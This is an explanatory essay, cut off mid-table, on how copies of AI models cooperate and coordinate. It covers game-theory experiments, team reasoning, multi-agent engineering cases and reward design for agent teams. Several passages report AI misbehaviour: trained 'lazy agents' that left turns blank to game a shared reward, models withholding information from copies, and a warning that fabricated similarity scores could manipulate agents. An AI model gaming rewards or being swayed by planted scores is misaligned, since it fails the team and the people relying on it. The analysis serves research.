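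Kundu and colleagues point out that at a score of 50%, there is only a 25% chance that both of the other players will contribute as well, but a contributor doesn't need both. If nobody is contributing, a player who switches to contributing gets back 0.5 from its own unit and expects another 0.5*b* from each of the other two. When *b* is above 1/2, the total, 0.5 + *b*, exceeds the 1 it would otherwise have kept. On the similarity theory, then, the models that held back at high scores were more cautious than their own interests required. Developers who run a thousand instances can't assume that cooperation between two copies will carry over to the whole group.

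#### Meaningless scores

In another experiment, the researchers told the models that the score came from a particular test. Some tests seemed relevant, such as questions about Newcomb's problem. In two others, an outside process generated die rolls or coin tosses for each agent, so the score contained no information about how either agent would behave.

The choice of test made little difference to most models. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated in response to scores based on random noise. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified these scores as meaningless, and when the score was 100%, one of them still cooperated about 25% of the time and the other about 67%.

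The researchers then measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on real tests, and told the models the results. When told their agreement scores from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models defected nearly every time and averaged 1.02 points. When told their scores from a test of moral choices, they averaged 1.73. The models and the game were the same, so the choice of test largely determined whether they cooperated.

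This makes similarity a risky basis for cooperation. A model that accepts any high similarity score could cooperate with an agent that is going to defect, and Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate deployed agents with made-up scores.

#### Cooperation without concern for the other player

Kundu and colleagues used another language model to sort the reasons in the traces into 17 categories. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason for every model in every setting. Superrational reasoning became more common as the score rose, appearing in up to 96% of traces. Concern for the total payoff was rare throughout.

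The six models therefore seem to have cooperated because they thought it would get them more points. The prompt gave them that goal, so their cooperation is weak evidence of what they would value without the instruction. Their written traces may leave out some of what led to their answers, but their choices support the same explanation. They defected at 0% similarity, even though cooperating would still have raised the total by 1.

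So when two instances cooperate in Game 1, we can't conclude that they have a shared utility. A better test would be to tell an instance that its partner's choice has nothing to do with its own. An instance that values the total payoff should still cooperate, and one that cooperated only because it expected its partner to choose alike should defect. The difference could matter if an instance that had worked well with its copies started working with a different model, or with a copy that had a very different context.

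This kind of cooperation may become more common. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential decision theory more favourably.

### The same model or the same reasoning

If cooperation depends only on the correlation between players' decisions, it shouldn't matter whether the other player is a copy. Za, Panos and Čuhel tested this in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, using seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. A model that seems to favour its copies may therefore be cooperating only because it expects them to choose as it does.

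This is good for cooperation between different models, but it also means that an instance gives a copy no special treatment once it has reason to think the copy will choose differently. Za and colleagues also found that telling models to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. A developer who gave that instruction to a mixed team could make some members more cooperative and others less so.

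*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) compares 23 models in all 276 possible pairs, including each model paired with itself. It reports that models cooperated more when their internal representations were more alike. But it defines cooperation broadly, and some of its games mainly test whether players understand what the other means. In most of the games, players also saw each other's choices and reasoning after every round. Similar models may have done better because they understood each other, without treating their own choices as evidence of what the other would choose.

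Instances usually won't have a similarity score, so they would have to judge for themselves how alike they are. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that planned ahead by predicting both their observations and their own actions. In simple social dilemmas, these agents consistently settled into stable cooperation. According to Kundu and colleagues, the agents judged their similarity from their past games together, or from how each had played against the same third parties.

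The theory behind this comes from *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, an earlier paper by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025). Standard game theory treats a player as separate from the world it predicts, whereas an *embedded* agent treats itself as part of that world and is uncertain about how it will decide. When it considers cooperating, it learns something about what agents like itself do, and so about what a similar partner is likely to do.

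Suppose an agent in Game 1 thinks there is a probability *q* that its partner reasons exactly as it does, and a probability 1 − *q* that its partner chooses independently. If they reason alike, cooperating gives the agent 1 more than defecting, because it gets 2 instead of 1. If they don't, cooperating gives it 1 less. Cooperation is worthwhile when *q* − (1 − *q*) > 0, so the threshold is again 1/2. But now the agent's experience determines *q*, and a single surprising defection could lower it sharply.

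In an *embedded equilibrium*, each player does what is best for itself given how similar the players really are. Mutual cooperation between exact copies in Game 1 is an embedded equilibrium, although it is never a Nash equilibrium. In a *subjective* embedded equilibrium, each player only has to do what is best for itself given how similar it believes the players are. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium if each agent starts by giving some probability to the true description of its world, including itself and the other agents.

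This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because agents that do well according to their own beliefs can still be wrong about how a partner would respond to a choice they never make. For example, two agents that always defect might never learn whether either would have cooperated if the other had.

### Copies that all defected at once

Very similar agents can also fail together. Anthropic's agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma all defected at once even though they could communicate. Anthropic gives this as an example of how agents with the same model and similar contexts tend to act alike, so that if one makes a bad decision, the others are likely to make it too.

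These agents were highly correlated, which on Hofstadter's argument should have made cooperation easy. Anthropic doesn't explain why they defected. Each may have planned to cooperate for a while and then defect before the others did. If they all calculated the same best moment to defect, nobody would have been left to exploit. Hofstadter similarly argues that a player who defects in the hope that the others will cooperate is relying on them to reason differently, which is less likely the more alike they are.

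The result is only one observation, and it doesn't contradict the experiments with similarity scores. Kundu's team told its models how similar they were, and most of the models used that information. Anthropic's agents may never have considered how similar they were, or may have reasoned like GPT-5.4 mini, which expected its twin to think the same way and defected anyway. Developers who rely on similarity therefore need instances that notice the correlation, estimate it accurately and treat it as a reason to cooperate. In a game like Game 1, instances that valued the total wouldn't need to do any of this.

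## Coordination failures that survive a shared utility

Instances that all value the same total have no reason to compete, but they can still miss the best result. In Game 1 they should reach it, because cooperating raises the total whatever the partner does. In many other situations, an instance's best choice depends on what the others will do or on facts only they know, and sharing a goal doesn't give it that information.

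### When the best choice depends on the partner

In Game 2, two instances that value the total can both defect, leaving them with a total of 2. Each is doing what is best given the other's choice, because cooperating alone would lower the total to 1. They would have got 4 if both had cooperated.

Moral philosophers found the same problem in *act-utilitarianism*, the theory that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances. Allan Gibbard raised it in a 1965 paper, "Rule Utilitarianism: Merely an Illusory Alternative?", and again in a 1971 dissertation, *Utilitarianism and Coordination*. Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives an example in which two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button and can't influence each other. The outcome is worth 10 if both push, 6 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. When neither pushes, each has done the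 best he could given what the other did, so both have followed act-utilitarianism, yet the outcome is worth 4 less than if both had pushed. Regan therefore calls the theory *indeterminate*, a term Parfit also uses.

Regan thinks, as most people would, that Whiff and Poof should obviously both push, but doesn't think act-utilitarianism makes this obvious. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued that two rational people with goodwill and the same information would act as if they had planned their choices together. Regan points out that this argument never uses the act-utilitarian principle, which requires only that each person do what is best given the other's choice.

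Whiff might instead treat both of Poof's choices as equally likely, since he knows nothing about what Poof will do. Pushing is then worth 5 on average and not pushing is worth 3. The same reasoning favours cooperation in Game 2, by 2.5 to 1.5. But Regan shows that it can fail when the players' positions differ. Suppose the outcome is worth 5 instead of 0 if Whiff pushes alone. For Whiff, pushing is now worth 7.5 on average and not pushing is worth 3, so he pushes. For Poof, pushing is worth 5 and not pushing is worth 5.5, so he doesn't push, and they end up with 5 instead of 10.

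Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, object that the other player doesn't choose at random. If the argument were sound, each player could work out that the other was certain to push, which contradicts the assumption that both choices were equally likely. The contradiction matters little in Game 2, because a player who becomes surer that its partner will cooperate has even more reason to cooperate. But because of it, the argument can't fully justify the choice for a player who knows that its partner is reasoning too.

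#### Would an agreement help?

If Whiff and Poof could talk, they could agree to push, but Regan thinks this might not be enough. If Poof keeps the agreement, Whiff should keep it, but if Poof breaks it, Whiff should break it too. Act-utilitarianism therefore allows them both to keep the agreement or both to break it, just as it allowed both outcomes before. Replying to D. H. Hodgson, a critic of act-utilitarianism, Mackie and Peter Singer had already argued that if one party to an agreement can affect the other's expectations even slightly, the effect will grow until both have good reason to keep it. Regan replies that they haven't shown why the agreement would affect expectations at all when neither party has an independent reason to keep it.

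Regan may be right in principle, but a shared utility does remove the usual reason for distrusting a promise. Gold and Colman explain an argument by the game theorist Robert Aumann that talk conveys nothing if each player wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself. In Game 2, a selfish player who intends to defect gets 3 if its partner cooperates and only 1 if its partner defects, so it would still promise to cooperate. An instance that values the total and intends to defect would want its partner to defect too, because the total would then be 2 instead of 1, so it would gain nothing by promising to cooperate. Its partner can still doubt, for other reasons, that it will do as it says.

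#### Regan's solution

In Regan's theory of *co-operative utilitarianism*, each person first identifies who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences. They then do their part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given.

The first step distinguishes this from a simpler rule, "do your part in the plan that would be best if everyone followed it". In Game 2, an instance following the simpler rule would cooperate even with a partner that was bound to defect, for a total of 1. An instance following Regan's theory would recognise that the partner wasn't cooperating and defect, for a total of 2. If the partner also followed the theory, both would cooperate, for a total of 4. Regan calls a theory *adaptable* if those who follow it always produce the best result they can as a group, however few of them there are. He proves that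 no theory can be adaptable if it only specifies which act each person should do, so people also need a procedure for finding out about one another.

This can be difficult, because Poof may be willing to cooperate only if he thinks Whiff is. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had dismissed Roy Harrod's earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan spends two chapters and an appendix arguing that it is neither. Instances could probably avoid much of the difficulty if they could read one another's instructions or record their commitments in a shared file.

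### Reasoning as a team

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed a related idea called *team reasoning*. Someone who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do, given what I expect the others to do?" They look for the combination of choices that would be best for the group, then do their own part in it.

Gold and Colman illustrate the difference with a game called Hi-Lo. Two players each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if they both choose High, 1 if they both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. In experiments, nearly everyone chooses High. But standard game theory can't explain why this is rational, because High is the better choice only for a player who expects the other to choose it, and the other player is in the same position.

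A shared utility can't solve Hi-Lo, because the players already have one. Team reasoning keeps their values the same but treats the pair as the one making the choice. The pair has only one best combination of choices, in which both players choose High.

Other explanations work less well as accounts of rational choice. One is that High stands out, as Grand Central Station might to two people who need to meet in New York. But this gives a player a reason to choose High only if the other player will choose it too. Another explanation is that people assume their partner will choose at random, which makes High the better bet. Some people may think this way, but doing so ignores the fact that their partner is also reasoning about what to choose.

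#### What if only some players reason this way?

Team reasoning solves Hi-Lo if both players know that both will use it. Bacharach also considers players who aren't sure of this. He uses ω for the probability that a player sees the problem as one for "us", and assumes that those who do will maximise the team's expected payoff, allowing for the chance that their partner doesn't see it that way.

Suppose that in Game 2 an instance that doesn't reason as a team always defects. A team-reasoning instance can then expect a total of 4ω + 1(1 − ω) = 1 + 3ω if team reasoners cooperate, and 2 if they defect, so cooperation is better when ω is above 1/3. In Game 1, the total is 3 even if only one instance cooperates, and 2 if neither does, so a team reasoner should cooperate however unlikely its partner is to do the same.

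Sugden finds that last result troubling, because the cooperator gets nothing while its partner gets 3. In Sugden's theory, people reason as a team only if they have some assurance that the others will too, and only if everyone involved benefits. Instances with a shared utility have no separate payoffs to sacrifice, so cooperating alone in Game 1 isn't unfair. But assurance still matters in Game 2, because an instance that cooperates alone there lowers the utility they all share.

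Sugden later allowed a team to settle on any convention that leaves its members better off than they could guarantee by acting alone, even if another convention would be better still. Both players choosing Low could then count as a solution to Hi-Lo. This may be realistic about how groups behave, but team reasoning was useful here because it ruled out Low, and Sugden's later version does not.

#### When should players reason as a team?

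Critics can fairly ask why a player would take up the team's point of view. Bacharach treats this as a matter of psychology. He holds that people find themselves thinking in terms of "we", and that games with one outcome that is best for everybody tend to make them do so. Sugden thinks people can choose to think this way, but that rationality doesn't require it. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that a theory of rational choice should tell us whether to act as individuals or as a group.

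Gold and Colman doubt that a theory of how best to achieve one's goals can show whether the individual's or the group's point of view is better. Judging between them requires a goal, and choosing either the individual's goal or the group's already favours that side. They think a moral argument for reasoning as a team is more promising. Hayward makes one in *Doing Our “Best”?*, which argues that utilitarians should accept both individual reasons and team reasons as fundamental, because altruists who follow only individual reasons often achieve less.

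The objection is less serious for instances with a shared utility than for people. Both points of view aim at the same total, so an instance only has to decide which way of thinking will achieve more, not whose goals matter. A developer can also use team reasoning without proving that it is rational, but does need to know that nearly all the instances will use it. In Game 2, a pair with only one team reasoner could end up with 1, while two individual reasoners would have got at least 2 by both defecting.

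### Copies that need to act differently

Team reasoning works when there is a single best combination of actions. Game 3 has two, because the best total, 5, requires one instance to defect and the other to cooperate, and either instance can take either role. Trying to do its part in the best plan doesn't help an instance that can't tell which part is its own.

Suppose two copies have the same prompt and nothing to distinguish them, such as a number or a role. The best they can do is to use the same probability, *q*, of cooperating, with each making its own random choice. Both then cooperate with probability *q*², exactly one cooperates with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), and both defect with probability (1 − *q*)². Their expected total is

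4*q*² + 5 × 2*q*(1 − *q*) + 2(1 − *q*)² = 2 + 6*q* − 4*q*².

This is highest at *q* = 3/4, where it equals 4.25.

| How the copies choose | Both cooperate | Exactly one cooperates | Both defect | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both always cooperate** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| **Each tosses a fair coin** | 25% | 50% | 25% | 4 |
| **Each cooperates with probability 3/4** | 56.25% | 37.5% | 6.25% | 4.25 |
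| **Assigned roles** | 0% | 100% | 0% | 5 |

The copies are most likely to choose differently if each tosses a coin, but then both defect a quarter of the time, and that loss cancels the gain from choosing differently. Even with the best probability of defecting, they get only a quarter of the gain from assigned roles.

Regan discusses a similar case in which the outcome is worth 3 if both people push, 4 if only one does and nothing if neither does. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had suggested that act-utilitarians in such cases should choose at random, using whatever probability would be best for everyone to use. Here that means pushing 80% of the time, for an average of 3.2. As Regan notes, this is less than the 4 they would get if only one pushed.

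#### A theorem about symmetric teams

Emmons and colleagues prove that in teams like this, where interchangeable players share a common payoff, every symmetric local optimum is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy is *symmetric* if every player uses the same probabilities, and it is a *local optimum* if no small change that all the players make together would raise the payoff. At a Nash equilibrium, no single player can raise the payoff by changing strategy alone, even by making a large change.

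The proof turns one player's improvement into a small improvement for everyone. If both copies in Game 3 always cooperate, either one could defect alone and raise the total by 1. Now let both copies defect 1% of the time. There is a 1.98% chance that exactly one of them defects, which raises the total by 1, and a 0.01% chance that both do, which lowers it by 2. The expected total rises from 4 to 4.0196. When the change is small enough, the chance that two players switch at once is much smaller than the chance that only one does. So if one player could gain by switching, the original strategy wasn't a local optimum.

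If its partner cooperates three quarters of the time (*q* = 3/4), a copy gets an expected total of 4.25 whether it cooperates or defects, so this argument no longer yields any improvement.

The result matters for AI because developers often train a single set of weights that every member of a team shares. Emmons and colleagues point out that if this training reaches a symmetric local optimum, retraining just one copy can't raise the team's payoff, and at least two would have to change.

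Changing the two copies' probabilities of cooperating in opposite directions can help, though. If one copy in Game 3 cooperates with probability 3/4 + *d* and the other with probability 3/4 − *d*, the expected total is 4.25 + 4*d*², so any difference between them raises it. At *d* = 1/4, one copy always cooperates, the other does so half the time, and the total is 4.5. If the second copy then stops cooperating, the total rises to 5.

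Emmons and colleagues prove that, apart from some special cases, a symmetric local optimum can withstand small joint changes only if it involves no randomness. They also generated random common-payoff games with two to five players and two to five actions each. The best symmetric strategy they found was random, and so unstable in this sense, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game. Random games aren't a representative sample of the tasks people give to AI teams, but the result suggests that Game 3 isn't a rare exception.

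Instability can help if it leads copies to specialise, but it can also make things worse. A copy that is indifferent between cooperating and defecting has no particular reason to keep cooperating with probability 3/4. Suppose two users each set their copy to defect every time, expecting the other copy to continue as before. Neither expects this to do harm, but together they reduce the total to 2.

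Acting alike isn't always a serious handicap. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that get 1 if they all choose action *a*, and very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*. Any other combination gives them nothing. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, they would reach the second outcome only about 39% of the time. They do much better by all choosing *a*, and assigning roles would improve on that only negligibly.

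### How copies get in each other's way

Anthropic's agents showed that copies of one AI strongly tend to make the same choices. Of 30 agents, 18 gave their branch of a project the same name, though they could have picked almost any name. In a writers' workshop with no assigned subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to work together while each made something impressive, over half the agents chose to build either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by simulating light) or a compiler that could compile itself. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

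A duplicated branch name is easy to fix, but the flooded job queue did much more harm because each agent's attempts to get through made it harder for the others. The system received more than 20,000 requests for each job it accepted. One agent polling 30 times a second might have done little damage, but they all did the same. Each agent was trying to get its own jobs through, so conflicting interests may have made the problem worse. But agents that cared only about the total number of completed jobs would also have needed a way to take turns.

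Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a clearer case, since the agents had one product to build. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 instances of Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. At first the instances had many separate tests to pass, and they used a simple lock to divide the work. An instance claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two instances claimed the same task, the version-control software rejected the second claim, and that instance had to choose another task.

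The lock let identical instances follow identical instructions and still end up with different work. In Game 3, two copies that were both told "defect if you are the first to claim that role, and cooperate otherwise" would get 5 every time, without knowing in advance which of them would be first.

But locks work only if there are separate tasks to claim. When the instances moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they had one huge task, so every instance hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Sixteen instances achieved little more than one would have. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the files, chosen at random, and leaving the rest to the new compiler. Different instances then hit different bugs and could work in parallel.

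#### Can agents divide the work themselves?

In one Anthropic experiment, 45 agents with the same prompt searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. They could coordinate through a forum, and they built their own tools and began to specialise in different kinds of flaw. The team of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned its own code to search, found 21 using 6.5 million tokens.

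This comparison probably overstates the team's advantage. About half of the flaws the team found were outside the directories assigned to the independent agents, and within those directories the two methods cost about the same per flaw. Still, the two searches had only 12 flaws in common, so the team did find some that the assigned searches missed.

Searching for flaws is also an easy task to share, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a harder task, which was to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes.

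In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but merged few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, but mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

The researchers also tried assigning agents to teams with different responsibilities and appointing one agent as chief executive. Neither made much difference, and all the resulting games were bad. Assigning roles solves Game 3 completely because the two parts fit together by definition. But in a large program, an agent can do its assigned job exactly and still produce code that doesn't work with the rest.

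### Facts that only one instance has

Two copies of a model have the same knowledge from training, but each also has information from its own context, such as the files it has read or the results of its tests. A shared utility gives an instance a motive to pass on a useful fact, but doesn't reveal which facts the others lack or which will matter.

Psychologists study this problem with *hidden-profile* tasks. The facts that everybody in a group knows point to the wrong answer, while the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the members. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give an example with four agents and three possible places of refuge:

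- **West City** is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies.
- **East Town** is through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers.
- **North Hill** has only a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it.

All four agents know this. Each also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the group should choose North Hill, which still has a driveway. But an agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to think that fact is important.

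Voting can make the mistake stable. If three of the four agents vote for East Town, the fourth can't change the majority by voting for North Hill. It is therefore an equilibrium for all four to vote for East Town, even though they all want the group to choose correctly.

#### How well groups of models do

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 65 of these tasks. After discussion, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time on average, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. No agent gained from a wrong answer, so conflicting interests can't explain the gap.

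People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. *Consilience* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, who found that groups spent much more of their discussions on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew.

The models in that study are now old, but most of the newer ones that Anthropic tested in 2026 did no better. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job, in 400 episodes for each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

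These figures overstate how often groups fail at ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead. Li's team kept a generated task only if agents with partial information got it right at most 20% of the time. The results show that a strong model can belong to a weak group. They also suggest that the problem can shrink as models improve, although even Mythos 5 fell well short of what one fully informed agent could do.

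#### Sharing facts or using them

Li and colleagues tested whether the groups failed to share the facts or failed to use them. On 18 of the tasks, they had each agent's first message automatically include everything it knew. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything helped much less.

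A short procedure worked fairly well without requiring full disclosure. For two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each summarised the best evidence and the remaining uncertainty. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to 72.7%.

Adding more discussion or more agents didn't reliably help. GPT-4.1 did best with 15 rounds of discussion and worse with 20. Discussion raised its accuracy by about 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven. That comparison is rough because the larger groups had different tasks, with only five tasks for each group size. Groups of six also did better than groups of five.

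Making one agent in four argue against the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. Adding a dissenter to a group that already shares its facts well may only waste time and reduce agreement.

Groups also have to decide how far to trust a fact that only one member reports. Anthropic tested this separately by giving an agent reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Instances with a shared utility have no reason to lie to each other, but they can misread a file or make something up by mistake. Making them more willing to believe a single report would help with hidden profiles but make these errors more dangerous.

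Full disclosure also becomes impractical in a large team. Four agents can easily read one another's facts, but a thousand instances can't all read everything the others have seen. They need a way to find the facts relevant to their own work.

### How dozens of instances proved Fermat's Last Theorem

Instances of Claude managed this in September 2026, when they produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive integers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, but making it checkable by computer meant filling in every step that human readers take for granted. Dozens of instances did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The final version used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

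The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that Columbia University's DAPLab and its collaborators had built for this kind of work. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs.

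When an agent split a statement into smaller ones, Prove2Me recorded how they depended on each other. Any agent could then look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. This let agents with the same goal choose different tasks without having to remember the whole plan or reconstruct it from one another's messages. The platform kept each statement and its proof in separate files, so many agents could work at once without editing the same one. It also stored a description of every statement in ordinary language, which agents could search for results to reuse, so an agent that proved something useful didn't have to guess who would need it.

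Tianyi Peng, the researcher running the project, still occasionally told the agents what to prioritise, for example by asking them to "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon". The switch to Prove2Me also wasn't a controlled experiment, so it is hard to say how much each feature contributed.

The second proof, by 1,000 agents in November, shows that a team can succeed without this platform or a researcher's guidance. Martin and colleagues gave the agents a general-purpose database instead, partly because it could handle many agents writing to it at once. They told the lead agent to divide up the problem and assign the parts. The team used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof a seventh as long.

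But the researchers gave the second team a one-sentence outline of the argument, 47 results from the first proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. The list already divided up part of the problem. The researchers also gave each of the 1,000 agents a separate virtual machine, because when agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

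The lead agent seems to have been much more useful here than the chief executive was in the fantasy-game experiment. The newer model may explain some of the difference, and the task probably explains some too. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, so an agent can build on another's theorem without trusting its author or understanding how the proof works. A theorem also stays proved whatever the other agents do. There is no such check on whether one agent's part of a game will be fun to play, or will still fit after the others change theirs.

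## Training and instructing instances to serve a group objective

Developers can try to give instances a shared utility by rewarding the team's result during training or by putting the group's goal in the prompt. Neither method is reliable. A team's result reveals little about which members contributed to it. In one experiment, several models told to maximise the group's revenue still withheld free information from their own copies.

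### One score for the whole team

The simplest way to train a team is to give every member the same score, such as 1 if the team's final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This *team reward* turns training into a common-payoff game, even for an instance that learns to pursue its own score.

It is hard to work out whose behaviour earned the score, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*. Suppose 100 agents each add to a total, and each agent's contribution varies independently from run to run with a standard deviation of one unit. Independent variances add up, so the other 99 agents' combined contribution has a variance of 99 and a standard deviation of √99, or about 10 units. Each agent accounts for only 1% of the variance in the total, so if one does a unit better than usual, the variation among the others can easily hide the improvement.

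With 100 agents sharing a team reward, training would need about 800 runs of each of two ways of acting that differ by one unit before the difference was twice its standard error. With 10,000 agents, it would need about 80,000. Copies with the same weights need fewer runs when they all face the same choice, because each run then provides 100 trials of it. This doesn't help with choices that only one agent faces. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, gives the example of a message that exposes a flaw in a plan, which can turn a failing run into a success but gets no more credit from a team reward than routine messages do.

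The same weakness allows *lazy agents*, which contribute little but receive the same score as everyone else. Researchers had described them in simpler learning systems by 2018. Under a team reward, a lazy agent has the same interests as its teammates and may never have learned to do more, whereas a free-rider in the public goods game gains by keeping its unit.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found this problem in a team of two agents that solved math questions. Both agents ran on the same weights. One planned and monitored the work, and the other was supposed to do the reasoning. Training gave every turn the same credit, based on the final answer. To measure a turn's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to it and checked how much the model's predictions for the next turn changed.

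The reasoning agent's influence shrank during training. It often left its turn blank or copied the planner's text. The team's score on MATH500, a standard set of math problems, was 75.0 before training and 74.4 afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divided the credit for each turn by the number of turns. Each turn in a successful two-turn run got a weight of 1/2, while each turn in a successful four-turn run got 1/4. Training therefore favoured short runs, and runs with blank or trivial turns tended to be short. Removing the division helped but didn't solve the problem. An instruction to avoid trivial answers raised the score to 75.6. The researchers' full method, which also gave credit to steps that influenced what came next, reached 78.4.

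### Measuring what one agent added

An older remedy is the *difference reward*. If G is the team's result, agent *i* receives

G(all) − G(all without agent *i*'s action).

"Without" can mean replacing the action with a default, such as doing nothing. Agent *i* can't affect the second term, so any action that raises its own reward also raises the team's result by the same amount. In the example with 100 agents, the other 99 contributions appear in both terms and cancel out, which removes the noise.

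An agent's difference reward is the group's payoff minus what that payoff would have been if the agent had taken a default action, here defection. A defector's reward is therefore always 0. In Game 1, a cooperator's reward is 4 − 3 = 1 if its partner cooperates and 3 − 2 = 1 if its partner defects, so cooperating is always better. In Game 2, the reward for cooperating is 4 − 1 = 3 with a cooperator but 1 − 2 = −1 with a defector, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The difference reward gives each agent a clearer signal of its own effect on the group, but it doesn't solve the coordination problem in Game 2.

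Before 2025, most work on credit assignment involved much simpler agents than language models. A 2018 method called COMA compared an agent's action with the alternatives it could have chosen. QMIX, from the same year, combined a separate value for each agent into a value for the team. According to *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), methods like QMIX usually make assumptions that don't suit language, because the effect of a message can depend heavily on its context.

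One advantage of language-model teams is that their messages leave a written record. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a method that reruns the team from a recorded decision with a different choice, which comes close to measuring a difference reward directly. Doing this for every message would take a lot of compute in long tasks, so *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization* proposes estimates that often need no extra runs.

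### How developers reward teams now

In August 2025, most systems with several language-model agents relied on handwritten prompts to divide the work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would start training models to coordinate instead. Six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model with a trained "Agent Swarm", which it describes in *Kimi K2.5* (2026). One agent, the orchestrator, splits a task among subagents. Moonshot reports swarms of up to 100 subagents.

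Schmid explains in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* that Moonshot trains only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents' weights frozen. This avoids having to decide how much credit each subagent deserves, but it prevents the subagents from learning to give the orchestrator more useful answers.

The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

task result + λ₁ × (bonus for working in parallel) + λ₂ × (bonus for finished subtasks).

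With only the first bonus, the orchestrator could earn more by launching subagents that did nothing useful. The second bonus discourages this. Moonshot reduces the bonuses' weights, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero during training, so by the end only the task result counts.

Zhang's survey sorts the rewards for language-model teams into eight families. Among the publications it covers, the most common approaches are combining several kinds of reward (15 entries) and using a shared reward (10). Only four reward agents individually. The collection is hand-picked, so these counts don't show what is most common in industry. Zhang also reviewed public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code in May 2026, but couldn't determine from it whether either company trained its agents to coordinate. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI now suspects that training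 agents to work as subagents contributed to a security incident that summer.

*From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of training a research team in which a main agent sends subagents to search the web, each starting from the same model. The table shows the results on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. An AI judge decided which subagent reports were helpful or harmful.

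| Training | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting model** | 72.5% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
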